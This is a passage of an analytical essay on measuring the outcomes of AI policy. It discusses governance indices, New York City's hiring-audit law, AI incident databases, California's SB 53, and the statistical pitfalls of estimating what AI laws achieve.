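The main argument for indices is that they can influence governments, which is also what made Doing Business worth manipulating. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed their business regulations in response to being publicly ranked, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. Tables of statutes are unlikely to have that effect. If an AI index rewarded the right things, the same pressure could get a neglected subject onto a cabinet's agenda.

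This may already be happening. EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* credits the index's first edition with informing AI policy in Kenya and Colombia. EWMI is a partner in the project, and the claim doesn't show that either government would have acted differently without the index. But civil servants do use such reports when they draft a strategy.

Puerta Pereira emphasizes knowledge more than pressure, arguing that indices make AI policy visible and comparable, so outsiders can hold governments to account. This depends on publishing the component scores as well as the total. Oxford Insights, for example, publishes all six pillar scores for every country, so anyone can discover that its ranks don't match a plain average.

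Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which compares the strength of countries' AI sectors, goes further and lets users change the weights. Makers of governance indices could do the same and publish the range of ranks that reasonable weights produce. Using only the two sets of weights compared above, Denmark would rank 5th to 11th and China 8th to 12th. A range is less eye-catching than a single rank, but it would let readers see whether a country's two-place rise was larger than the effect of the weights.

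## How are the outcomes of AI policies recorded?

A law reduces harm only if the people it binds comply, their compliance changes the AI systems they build or use, and the changed systems do less harm. Suppose 60% of companies comply with a law, compliance changes the systems of half of those, and each changed system does 20% less harm. If every company did the same amount of harm to begin with, the law prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6% of the total harm.

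Policy trackers record rules but not their outcomes. Governments rarely report outcomes either. Aaronson's audit of an OECD database found only four evaluations among 814 entries. Researchers therefore have to look elsewhere for separate evidence of compliance, changes to AI systems, and harm.

### A hiring law in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, programs that score or sort applicants for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates have received notice. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

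The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law can make hiring fairer only if bad results deter applicants or make employers fear lawsuits.

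For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both.

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the 5% figure is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool if its output is the only thing an employer considers, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one of them be covered, and each employer judges this for itself. An employer with no audit or notice on its website may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. It may also be waiting for an auditor, withholding a bad result, sending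 its notices by email, or posting them where nobody can find them. Only some of these are violations. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where the public can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law.

The compliance rate depends heavily on how many employers used covered tools, which is unknown. Of the 267 employers in the sample that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. If only those 14 used covered tools, compliance was 100%. If 100 employers did, it was 14%, and if all 267 did, it was 5%. Some employers also publish audits that may not be required, which can inflate the rate. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

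The research team also had Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but kept them out of its New York hiring because of the law. A regulator would want to know about that change in behaviour, but a count of audits does not record it. Whether the employer's applicants are better off depends on how fairly people now sort them.

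### What the published audits leave out

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is selection on the outcome by employers. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 50 get bad results. If all 50 with good results publish but only 5 of the others do, 9% of the published audits will have bad results, compared with 50% of all the audits.

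*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 9 in 386, which counts ratios rather than audits. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one. Both figures are accurate, but an advocate on either side could mislead readers by quoting only one.

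Missing data adds more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the tool in the example above had also assessed 20 applicants whose sex was not recorded. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If it passed all 20, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They think it unlikely that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

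Finding out whether the tools improved also requires the old audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the earlier results, so the researchers had to save their own copies. They had 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13. The law does not require employers to report a tool's version number, so even a matched pair may describe two different programs.

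### Few complaints

The city's records are no better as a measure of compliance. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told a city council committee that the department had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. The commissioner also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and got no new resources for the job when the law passed.

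In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. Auditors had phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Real complaints may have been lost the same way, and many people with a valid complaint will never call, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. The department would therefore be expected to receive few complaints whether nearly every employer complied or hardly any did.

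New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. Neither review could therefore catch an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious violation. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to study why complaints were so rare. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though its methods were very unlikely to find any.

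| Step | Evidence for Local Law 144 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | In force since July 2023 | Which employers it covers |
| Compliance | 18 of 391 employers had posted audits in late 2023 | How many of the others had to |
| Changed systems | One employer kept its tools out of New York hiring | How many others changed or dropped a tool |
| Less harm | None | Whether fewer applicants suffer discrimination |

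A dataset built for statistical work would probably reduce this table to one column, "law present", with a 1 for New York City from July 2023. That entry would be correct but, like AGORA's row for Utah's chatbot law, would not show whether anyone complied. It would also miss changes in enforcement. The entry for 2026 would still be 1, although WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

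The "law present" column also doesn't distinguish between laws. Connecticut's SB 5, which takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027, draws on laws such as New York's but requires only notices, not bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). It would still be coded 1. If an analyst found that discrimination was no lower in places coded 1, the reason might be that audits don't work, that few employers did them, or that some of the laws never required them. Separate columns for each year's inspections, fines and current audits would at least show which explanations remain possible.

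### Harms that reach the news

Researchers mostly use incident databases for data on harm itself. Members of the public submit reports, mainly news articles, to the AI Incident Database. Its editors decide whether a report describes an AI incident and group all reports of the same event under one entry.

This handles duplicates well but makes the database dependent on a few volunteers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. The number of reports attached to an incident was supposed to indicate public interest, but it often reflects the work of one prolific submitter. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

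The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on software instead. It draws on Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

1. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm.
2. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where AI caused harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
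3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the most common answer decides the event's label.
4. Another model writes the summary and fills in fields such as the country and the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD's AI incident monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A death linked to a chatbot might therefore appear once when it happens, again when the family sues and a third time when the company settles. Harms that lead to lawsuits will tend to be overcounted, and a law that lets victims sue could raise the count without any new harm.

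The size of the monitor is also unclear. The same page gives its daily intake as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another, a difference of some 7,000 a year. In November 2024, language models replaced the older classification software. The OECD is recoding the earlier entries, but trends that cross that date are not safe to rely on until the recoding is complete.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's own analysis of the monitor, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Using shares is sensible because the total depends so much on method, but a theme's share can fall while the harm it covers rises. If privacy accounts for 100 of 500 incidents one year and 150 of 1,500 the next, its share falls from 20% to 10% even though there are 50 more privacy incidents.

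### Harms that never reach the news

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if 90% of one kind of harm gets through each filter, 53% ends up in the database. If 60% of another kind gets through each filter, under 5% does. The database would then show about eleven cases of the first kind for every one of the second, even if both were equally common.

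Harms are easily recorded when they go viral or a regulator investigates them, as with a shocking reply from an American chatbot or a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. The framework's example of a harm that is not easily recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No customer can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

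Recent studies that use these databases also find uneven coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report. None of the accounts came from a child. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports 424 incidents for the United States and 53 for China in a third collection, the AIAAIC repository, but this does not show that AI does eight times as much harm in the United States as in China.

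Incident databases don't record how many people use AI. If the number of chatbot users triples while incidents double, incidents per user fall by a third, but a chart of total incidents will make the problem appear to be getting worse.

### A law that changes its own measure

Researchers can compare reported AI harms from one year to the next if the share of harms that people report stays constant, but laws often change that share. A new law may require companies to report harms, give victims an office to call, or draw journalists' attention to the problem. Suppose AI causes 200 harms a year in a state and people report 25% of them, or 50. If a new law halves the number of harms and doubles the share reported, people will still report 50.

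| | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 200 | 25% | 50 |
| After the law | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| After a law that improves only reporting | 200 | 50% | 100 |

The number of reported harms equals the number of harms times the share reported, so nobody can calculate the change in harm from reports without separate evidence on that share. For example, if a law cut harms from 200 to 100 a year but also doubled the share reported, the number of reports would stay the same. If the law doubled the share reported without preventing any harm, harm would seem to have doubled.

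California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The portal did not exist before the act, so the first year with any reports will count as an increase from zero. Later increases might reflect more incidents, better detection or staff who have learned what to report.

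Developers also have some discretion, as New York's employers do. A report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute's text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. Before a developer can report an event, somebody at the company has to notice it and decide that it qualifies. If one developer monitors its models closely and reports all 10 of its incidents, while a careless one has 20 but notices and reports only 4, a ranking by number of reports would make the careless developer look more than twice as safe.

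Waiting to see whether the harm occurs is a poor way to judge the act. It chiefly addresses risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Suppose the act halves the chance of such a disaster from 2% to 1% a year, which would be a great success. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 82% without the act and 90% with it, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the act worked. Reports of lesser incidents are more informative because there are more of them, which is a good reason to collect them even though the totals are hard to interpret.

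The state could estimate what share of qualifying events a developer reports, much as one could estimate a tracker's coverage by sampling official gazettes. An inspector could read the developer's internal logs for a few randomly chosen weeks and count how many of the qualifying events had been reported. Outside researchers can't do this because they don't have the logs, and the statute tells the office to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

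### Investment, new companies and safety policies

Because harm is hard to count, people often judge AI laws by figures that already exist, such as investment or the number of new companies. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a way to protect communities while "ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive" (quoted in Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). In September 2026 the speaker of New York's city council, Julie Menin, defended new AI bills by saying that the council was not trying to stifle innovation (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) argues for more safeguards, but it also opens with the city's 2,000 AI startups and the new offices of Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

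Startup counts and investment totals are relevant to whether regulation drives companies away, but they are a crude measure of it. Local Law 144 binds employers, most of which are not AI companies, and it applies to New York jobs wherever the software's maker is based. A maker of hiring software gains little by moving to Texas, so the law could reduce its sales without changing the number of startups in the city. Investment totals also depend heavily on a few large deals. If one company raises $9 billion and 100 startups raise $10 million each, the total is $10 billion. If a law kept half the startups from raising anything, the total would fall by only 5%.

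Counting published safety policies is closer to the purpose of SB 53, since the act requires large developers to publish them. But Cal OES notes that the major developers were already doing so voluntarily. If eight of ten developers had a published policy before the act and all ten have one now, the count rises by two, although the act may also have made it harder for the first eight to withdraw theirs. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, so a vague policy counts as much as a strict one. The count also didn't change when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. Maginative doubts that publishing a policy would stop an AI system from doing something catastrophic.

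Each of these measures favours somebody. Investment figures favour developers and the officials who court them, because they leave out the applicants whom biased tools reject. Counts of safety policies favour large companies, which have staff to write them, and lawmakers, who can soon announce full compliance. A low complaint count favours both employers and the agency that is supposed to check them. Counts of harm are also slanted, because they leave out the good the systems do, including for applicants whom a prejudiced manager would have turned down. A harm database built from news reports will also make famous companies look worst.

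The fairest outcome to record is usually the one the law's sponsors named, fixed before anyone sees the data and paired with a measure of cost. For New York City's Local Law 144, that would be the rate at which each group of applicants advances to the next stage, at employers that use automated hiring tools and at employers that don't. Employers with audits already have to calculate such rates for their own tools. The city could collect them in one public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, and ask a sample of other employers for theirs.

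## Can such a dataset show that a policy works?

Suppose New York City built that archive and it showed the impact ratio for women rising from 0.75 to 0.85 in the years after Local Law 144. As with complaints about Utah's therapy chatbots, some or all of the change might have happened without the law.

The most common way to estimate how much of the change the law caused is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. If the ratio rose by 0.10 in New York and by 0.07 in cities without such a law, the estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. This estimate is right only if the ratio in New York would also have risen by 0.07 without the law. A tracker can supply the adopters and the dates, but it rarely includes the data needed to check that assumption.

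### Places without a law

Because a place without a policy has no row in a tracker, a researcher who works from the list alone has no comparison group.

Political scientists have argued for decades about a closely related mistake, selection on the outcome. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from research on economic growth. To learn why some developing countries grew so fast, scholars had studied Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. All five had kept their unions weak or under state control, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

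Geddes checked this by scoring developing countries on labour repression from 1 (free unions and frequent legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or run by the state, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, where growth was unusually high, the scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for 7%, and growth was slightly lower where repression was worse. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but the earlier scholars had not looked at them.

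A report on "what works" in AI policy makes a mistake if it studies only countries with few AI incidents. If 20 of 25 such countries have a national AI strategy, the strategy may seem to help explain the low number of incidents. But if 60 of the 75 countries with more incidents also have one, the share is 80% in both groups, and there is no link in the data between having a strategy and having few incidents.

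A tracker has the opposite gap, because it includes only places that have the supposed cause. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, warn that researchers may then credit the cause with anything the cases later have in common. But they reject other methodologists' advice to avoid studies without contrasting cases. When researchers know little about a subject, they may learn more from one or two cases than from a broad comparison that measures the wrong thing. A close study can also rule out some explanations and suggest new ones. The Cornell study of New York's hiring law had no comparison city, yet it showed that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which a table of cities coded 1 or 0 would not have revealed.

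Collier and Mahoney also doubt Geddes's example. Choosing only high-growth countries should normally weaken a correlation among them, but Geddes found a stronger one. They suspect that labour repression may have had different effects in different kinds of economy. They also think that adding three East Asian countries to one of Geddes's comparisons and reclassifying Chile, Argentina and Uruguay would restore much of the link between repression and growth. Geddes's warning about method holds even if the result about labour is wrong. Collier and Mahoney accept that studying unusual cases closely can't make them representative.

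The best way to test whether a policy works is to add a second table with one row for every place and year, including places without a law. This is manageable for the 50 US states, but missing a law that exists or listing one that doesn't weakens the result. Suppose a law cuts harm by 10 cases per state, and the researcher lists 26 states as having it and 24 as not. If three of those 24 states do have the law, the comparison group averages 1.25 fewer cases than it should (3 × 10 / 24), and the estimated effect shrinks from 10 to 8.75.

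False entries cause similar errors. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, an account of preliminary research at the university's business school, reports that nearly 400 of the 1,500 bills in NCSL's AI database had nothing to do with AI. If a quarter of the states marked as having a law had only an irrelevant one, a true effect of 10 would be estimated as 7.5.

### Why some places legislate first

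States do not adopt AI laws at random. The UC Davis researchers classified 1,116 state AI bills from 2020 to 2025, 175 of which became law, and found that Democratic states concentrate on funding and economic development, while Republican and politically divided states concentrate on product safety. A comparison of states with and without product safety laws is therefore partly a comparison of Republican and Democratic states. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* adds that states differ in their ability to implement AI, which could affect both their laws and their outcomes.

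Political differences may matter less for newer laws. Brennen finds that lawmakers in both parties are increasingly working on similar topics, although the share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026.

Harm can also prompt a law. Suppose a state that usually has 60 complaints about deepfakes a year has 100 one year, and the resulting scandal leads the legislature to act. The next year complaints return to 60, as they would have without the law. A neighbouring state without a law has 60 complaints every year, so a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly attribute a reduction of 40 complaints to the law. A researcher can often catch this error by plotting several earlier years. If the two states followed the same trend until the spike, the year just before the law is a poor baseline.

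Two studies of Chinese companies treat the adoption of AI policies as if it were random. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) examine how AI affects the firms that use it. Well-run firms may adopt AI sooner, so both studies use the number of AI policies in a firm's province as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects whether a firm adopts AI but has no other connection to how well the firm does.

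Both studies defend this choice by calling the local incentives "often unexpected". But a subsidy can surprise a firm and still follow from the province's plans. Provinces with fast-growing technology sectors probably write more AI policies, and their firms would probably have done better even without those policies. Policy counts also depend on how researchers search for policies. The first study found 1,343 policies for 2016 to 2022 in a legal database, and the second found 3,231 for 2011 to 2020 on government websites.

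A fairer comparison would be between states that passed a bill and states where a similar bill narrowly failed or was vetoed. The law had substantial support in both groups, so they should be more alike than adopters and states that never considered one. About 940 of the bills that UC Davis classified had not become law, which leaves some candidates for comparison, though close votes on the same text will be few. A tracker would also have to record how each bill failed, which AGORA's "Defunct" label doesn't do.

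### Laws that arrive together

Within about two weeks in autumn 2025, California enacted SB 53 on the most advanced AI models, SB 243 on companion chatbots, AB 853 on identifying AI-generated content and AB 621 on deepfake pornography. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, as SB 53 did, so laws from one session tend to start on the same day. Colorado's laws are more spread out, but *State Spotlight*, a review of the state's AI legislation, counts thirteen core AI laws since 2021.

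A researcher can't statistically separate the effects of laws that always occur together. Suppose complaints fall by six in every state that has both law A and law B, and stay level in every state that has neither. Law A may have prevented all six complaints, or it may have prevented eight while law B caused two. Adding more states with both laws would not show which is true. If some states had only law A and their complaints fell by two, the researcher could start to separate the effects.

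If no such states exist, the researcher can choose an outcome that only one of the laws is likely to change. AB 621 has no obvious effect on whether a companion chatbot discloses that it is not human, so a change in disclosure after January 2026 would point to SB 243. If there is no such outcome, it is better to report one estimate for the laws as a package. A legislator elsewhere could still use that estimate if they planned to copy the whole package.

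### Copied bills and Galton's problem

In the 1880s, the statistician Francis Galton objected to a study that compared customs across many societies. He argued that if one society had borrowed a custom from another, the two were not separate pieces of evidence. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, and it also affects comparisons of state AI laws.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tested how much wording AI bills borrow. It compared 1,804 bills introduced in Congress and the state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three *model bills*, templates that outside groups write for lawmakers to adapt. The human resources software company Workday reportedly promoted one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative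 Exchange Council (ALEC) each wrote one of the others.

Their software split every text into sentences and compared those with at least ten words. It measured similarity by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the model's sentences were each at least 80% similar to a sentence in the bill.

| Model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
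|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The 25 matches amount to 1.4% of the bills, but the true share of copied bills is probably much higher. The test covered only three templates and did not look for bills that copied one another. The largest group, 542 bills, dealt with deepfakes and other generated content, which is not the main subject of any of the three templates. The count also depends on the threshold for a match. A Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's model fell below it, while the software found an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed.

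UC Davis's preliminary results suggest a wider pattern, since a state is more likely to enact AI laws when its neighbours have done so. Neighbours may be copying each other, or they may simply have similar voters and industries. Either way, their outcomes will tend to move together, and a researcher who treats them as independent will be too confident. If states fall into groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* states carry about as much information as

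n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 states in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 20/3, or fewer than seven. The correct margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide as the one for 20 independent states.

Researchers usually allow for this by treating each group as a single cluster when they calculate the margin of error, although the standard formulas work badly with as few as four clusters. Trackers could help by recording which model bill or earlier state law a text comes from. Copying also helps research because if 20 states pass nearly the same text, the "law present" column means the same thing in all 20, which is not true of the hiring laws in New York City and Connecticut.

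### When one state's rule spreads

A company that has to change its product for California may find it cheaper to change it for everyone. Suppose a developer causes 10 harms a year in California and 10 in Texas. California passes a law, the developer changes its model nationwide, and harms fall to 6 a year in both states. The law prevented eight harms a year, but a difference-in-differences estimate with Texas as the comparison is (6 − 10) − (6 − 10) = 0, because the law reduced harms equally in both states.

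Comparing places can also overstate a policy's effect if the policy moves harm from one place to another. One employer in the Cornell study kept its hiring tools out of New York City and used them elsewhere. If a law pushes five harmful cases into a neighbouring state, so that the first state falls from 20 to 15 and the neighbour rises from 20 to 25, comparing the two gives an estimated reduction of 10, even though the total hasn't changed.

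Comparing places is safer when the outcome is tied to a place. An employer can obey a hiring rule for jobs in one city without changing how it hires in another, so selection rates by city should still differ. For SB 53, comparing companies makes more sense than comparing states. A researcher could compare developers just above the law's size threshold with those just below it. But there are few of either, and the smaller ones may copy the larger ones' safety policies. For laws like this, records of what companies did before and after the law may be the best evidence available.

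### Early and late adopters

States adopt similar laws in different years, which causes a problem that researchers long overlooked. Suppose two states do this, and the outcome is a benefit that would stay at 0 in both without a law.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (law from year 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late adopter (law from year 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The early law's effect grows from 1 to 3 as companies learn to comply. The late law has an effect of 1 in its first year. To estimate the late law's effect, a careless researcher might use the early adopter as the comparison, since its legal status did not change between years 2 and 3:

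(1 − 0) − (3 − 1) = −1

The late law seems to do harm because the early law was still improving matters in the comparison state.

The standard regression for such data, called *two-way fixed effects*, makes this comparison implicitly. It gives each place and each year its own baseline and estimates a single effect for all the laws. In the example, it gives equal weight to the faulty −1 and the sound comparison from year 2, which is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. Its estimate is therefore 0, although the true effects were 1, 3 and 1.

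Newer estimators avoid the error by never using a place that already has the law as the comparison. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna developed one of the best known, and Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille developed another, as did Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess. With only these two states, such methods can't estimate the late law's effect, because by year 3 no state without a law is left for comparison. If we add a third state that never legislates and stays at 0, the estimates for year 3 are (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1 for the late law and 3 for the early law. But the newer estimators don't correct for scandals that prompt laws, laws that arrive together or rules that spread across borders.

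### Studies that use AI laws as the cause

Few studies seem to make such comparisons with AI laws. At least three from 2026 do, all on deepfakes or other AI-made content. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studies state laws on AI in elections. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 policies on deepfakes. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent.

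| Study | Outcome data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | AI content in campaign websites, emails and posts on X, 2023–2025 | States with and without laws, by two-way fixed effects | No overall effect; slightly less AI content in federal races |
| Abraham and colleagues | Deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database | Three months before and after each policy | No significant change after most policies |
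| Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro | Weekly posts on three websites, November 2024 to September 2025 | Deepfake sections and other sections of the same sites | More deepfake activity on all three sites |

Gueorguieva and colleagues took their list of state election laws from NCSL, searched by hand for laws in states that NCSL did not cover, and ended with 26 states. They used detection software to estimate how much of each campaign's text and images came from AI. Across all offices, they found no measurable difference in AI use between candidates who ran under a law and those who did not.

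They found a small, statistically significant reduction for federal candidates, but it rests on very little evidence. This kind of regression estimates a law's effect from states that held races both before and after it. Of the 956 federal candidates, 938 ran in 2024 and the other 18 ran in special elections for the House of Representatives. The three special elections of 2023 were in Rhode Island, Utah and Virginia, and of these states only Utah had a law by the 2024 election. None of the states with special elections in 2025 had gained a law since the 2024 election. The federal result therefore seems to depend on how AI use changed in Utah between 2023 and 2024, compared with Rhode Island and Virginia. The 2023 data include at most six candidates.

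Another regression in the same study gives estimates with the opposite sign. Candidates in states with disclosure laws used about 6% more AI content than those in states without a law, and candidates in states with bans used about 15% more. That model relies more on differences between states, and lawmakers may be quicker to act where campaigns already use a lot of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that their results are descriptive and do not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

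The measured outcome also doesn't match what most of the laws cover. Seventeen of the 26 cover only deceptive content, so a candidate who has a chatbot write a page on farm policy breaks none of those 17. A law could stop every fake recording of an opponent and leave the measured amount of AI content almost unchanged. The study did not analyse video.

Abraham and colleagues adjusted the number of reported deepfake incidents for media attention and for the spread of deepfake software. They then compared the average for the three months before each of 22 deepfake policies with the average for the three months after. They had no comparison group, so any trend in reporting could be mistaken for an effect of the policy. For example, if monthly reports rose steadily from 1 to 6 over those six months for unrelated reasons, the average would rise from 2 to 5, and a policy with no effect would seem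 to have made things worse.

The windows also overlap. Facebook launched a contest to detect deepfakes in December 2019, and reports rose significantly over the next three months. Two California laws on deepfakes took effect in January 2020, and Facebook banned some deepfakes a few days later. We can't tell from the figures which of these events affected the number of reports, if any did. In the earliest part of the series, the database also recorded only about one deepfake incident every five months, so a single report could greatly change a three-month average.

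Abraham and colleagues call their results descriptive, but they also write that a TikTok policy of August 2020 "did work" and that large-scale governance has failed. Their evidence for the second claim includes the EU AI Act's entry into force in August 2024, six months before any of its bans applied, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a statement by governments at an AI safety summit that bound no company. Neither could reasonably be expected to reduce deepfakes within three months.

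Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of the TAKE IT DOWN Act has the strongest design of the three. The House passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for deepfake pornography, closed. The researchers looked at three other sites that host such material to see whether users stopped or moved elsewhere. One was the forum 4chan, and they do not name the other two, to avoid sending them visitors.

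For each site, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of sections without deepfakes that had closely followed the deepfake section before the bill passed. They used it to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have received without the two events. On one unnamed site, the deepfake section received about 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control. On 4chan, a section for requests received about 3,300 more, and 86% of a sample of 1,000 original posts there were requests for sexual deepfakes.

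They repeated the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the affected one, to judge whether such gaps could arise by chance. The 4chan section had the most extreme result of the ten, which would happen by chance one time in ten. A test with only ten sections cannot give stronger evidence.

The bill and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. Its authors acknowledge this, but in places they write that the bill's passage caused the increase. A compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act may also have contributed, since activity on the first site began to pull away in mid-March, around that deadline and before the House voted.

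Migration from MrDeepfakes probably explains only part of the increase. That site had received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while the first unnamed site alone gained more than five times as many a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, most of the new posts came from somewhere else. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read this as growth in demand that the law did not deter. But the comparison sections contain ordinary pornography, which depends much less on AI. If image generators became better or easier to use in spring 2025, the deepfake sections would have grown faster than the others even without the law or the closure.

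The study also measured the response to a law whose removal duty had not yet taken effect. President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year from then to set up a process for removing images when victims ask. The data end in September 2025, more than seven months before that deadline. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on any of the three sites, but the first test of the removal duty would be a repeat of the study with data from after May 2026.

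## What did pandemic and climate policy datasets manage to show?

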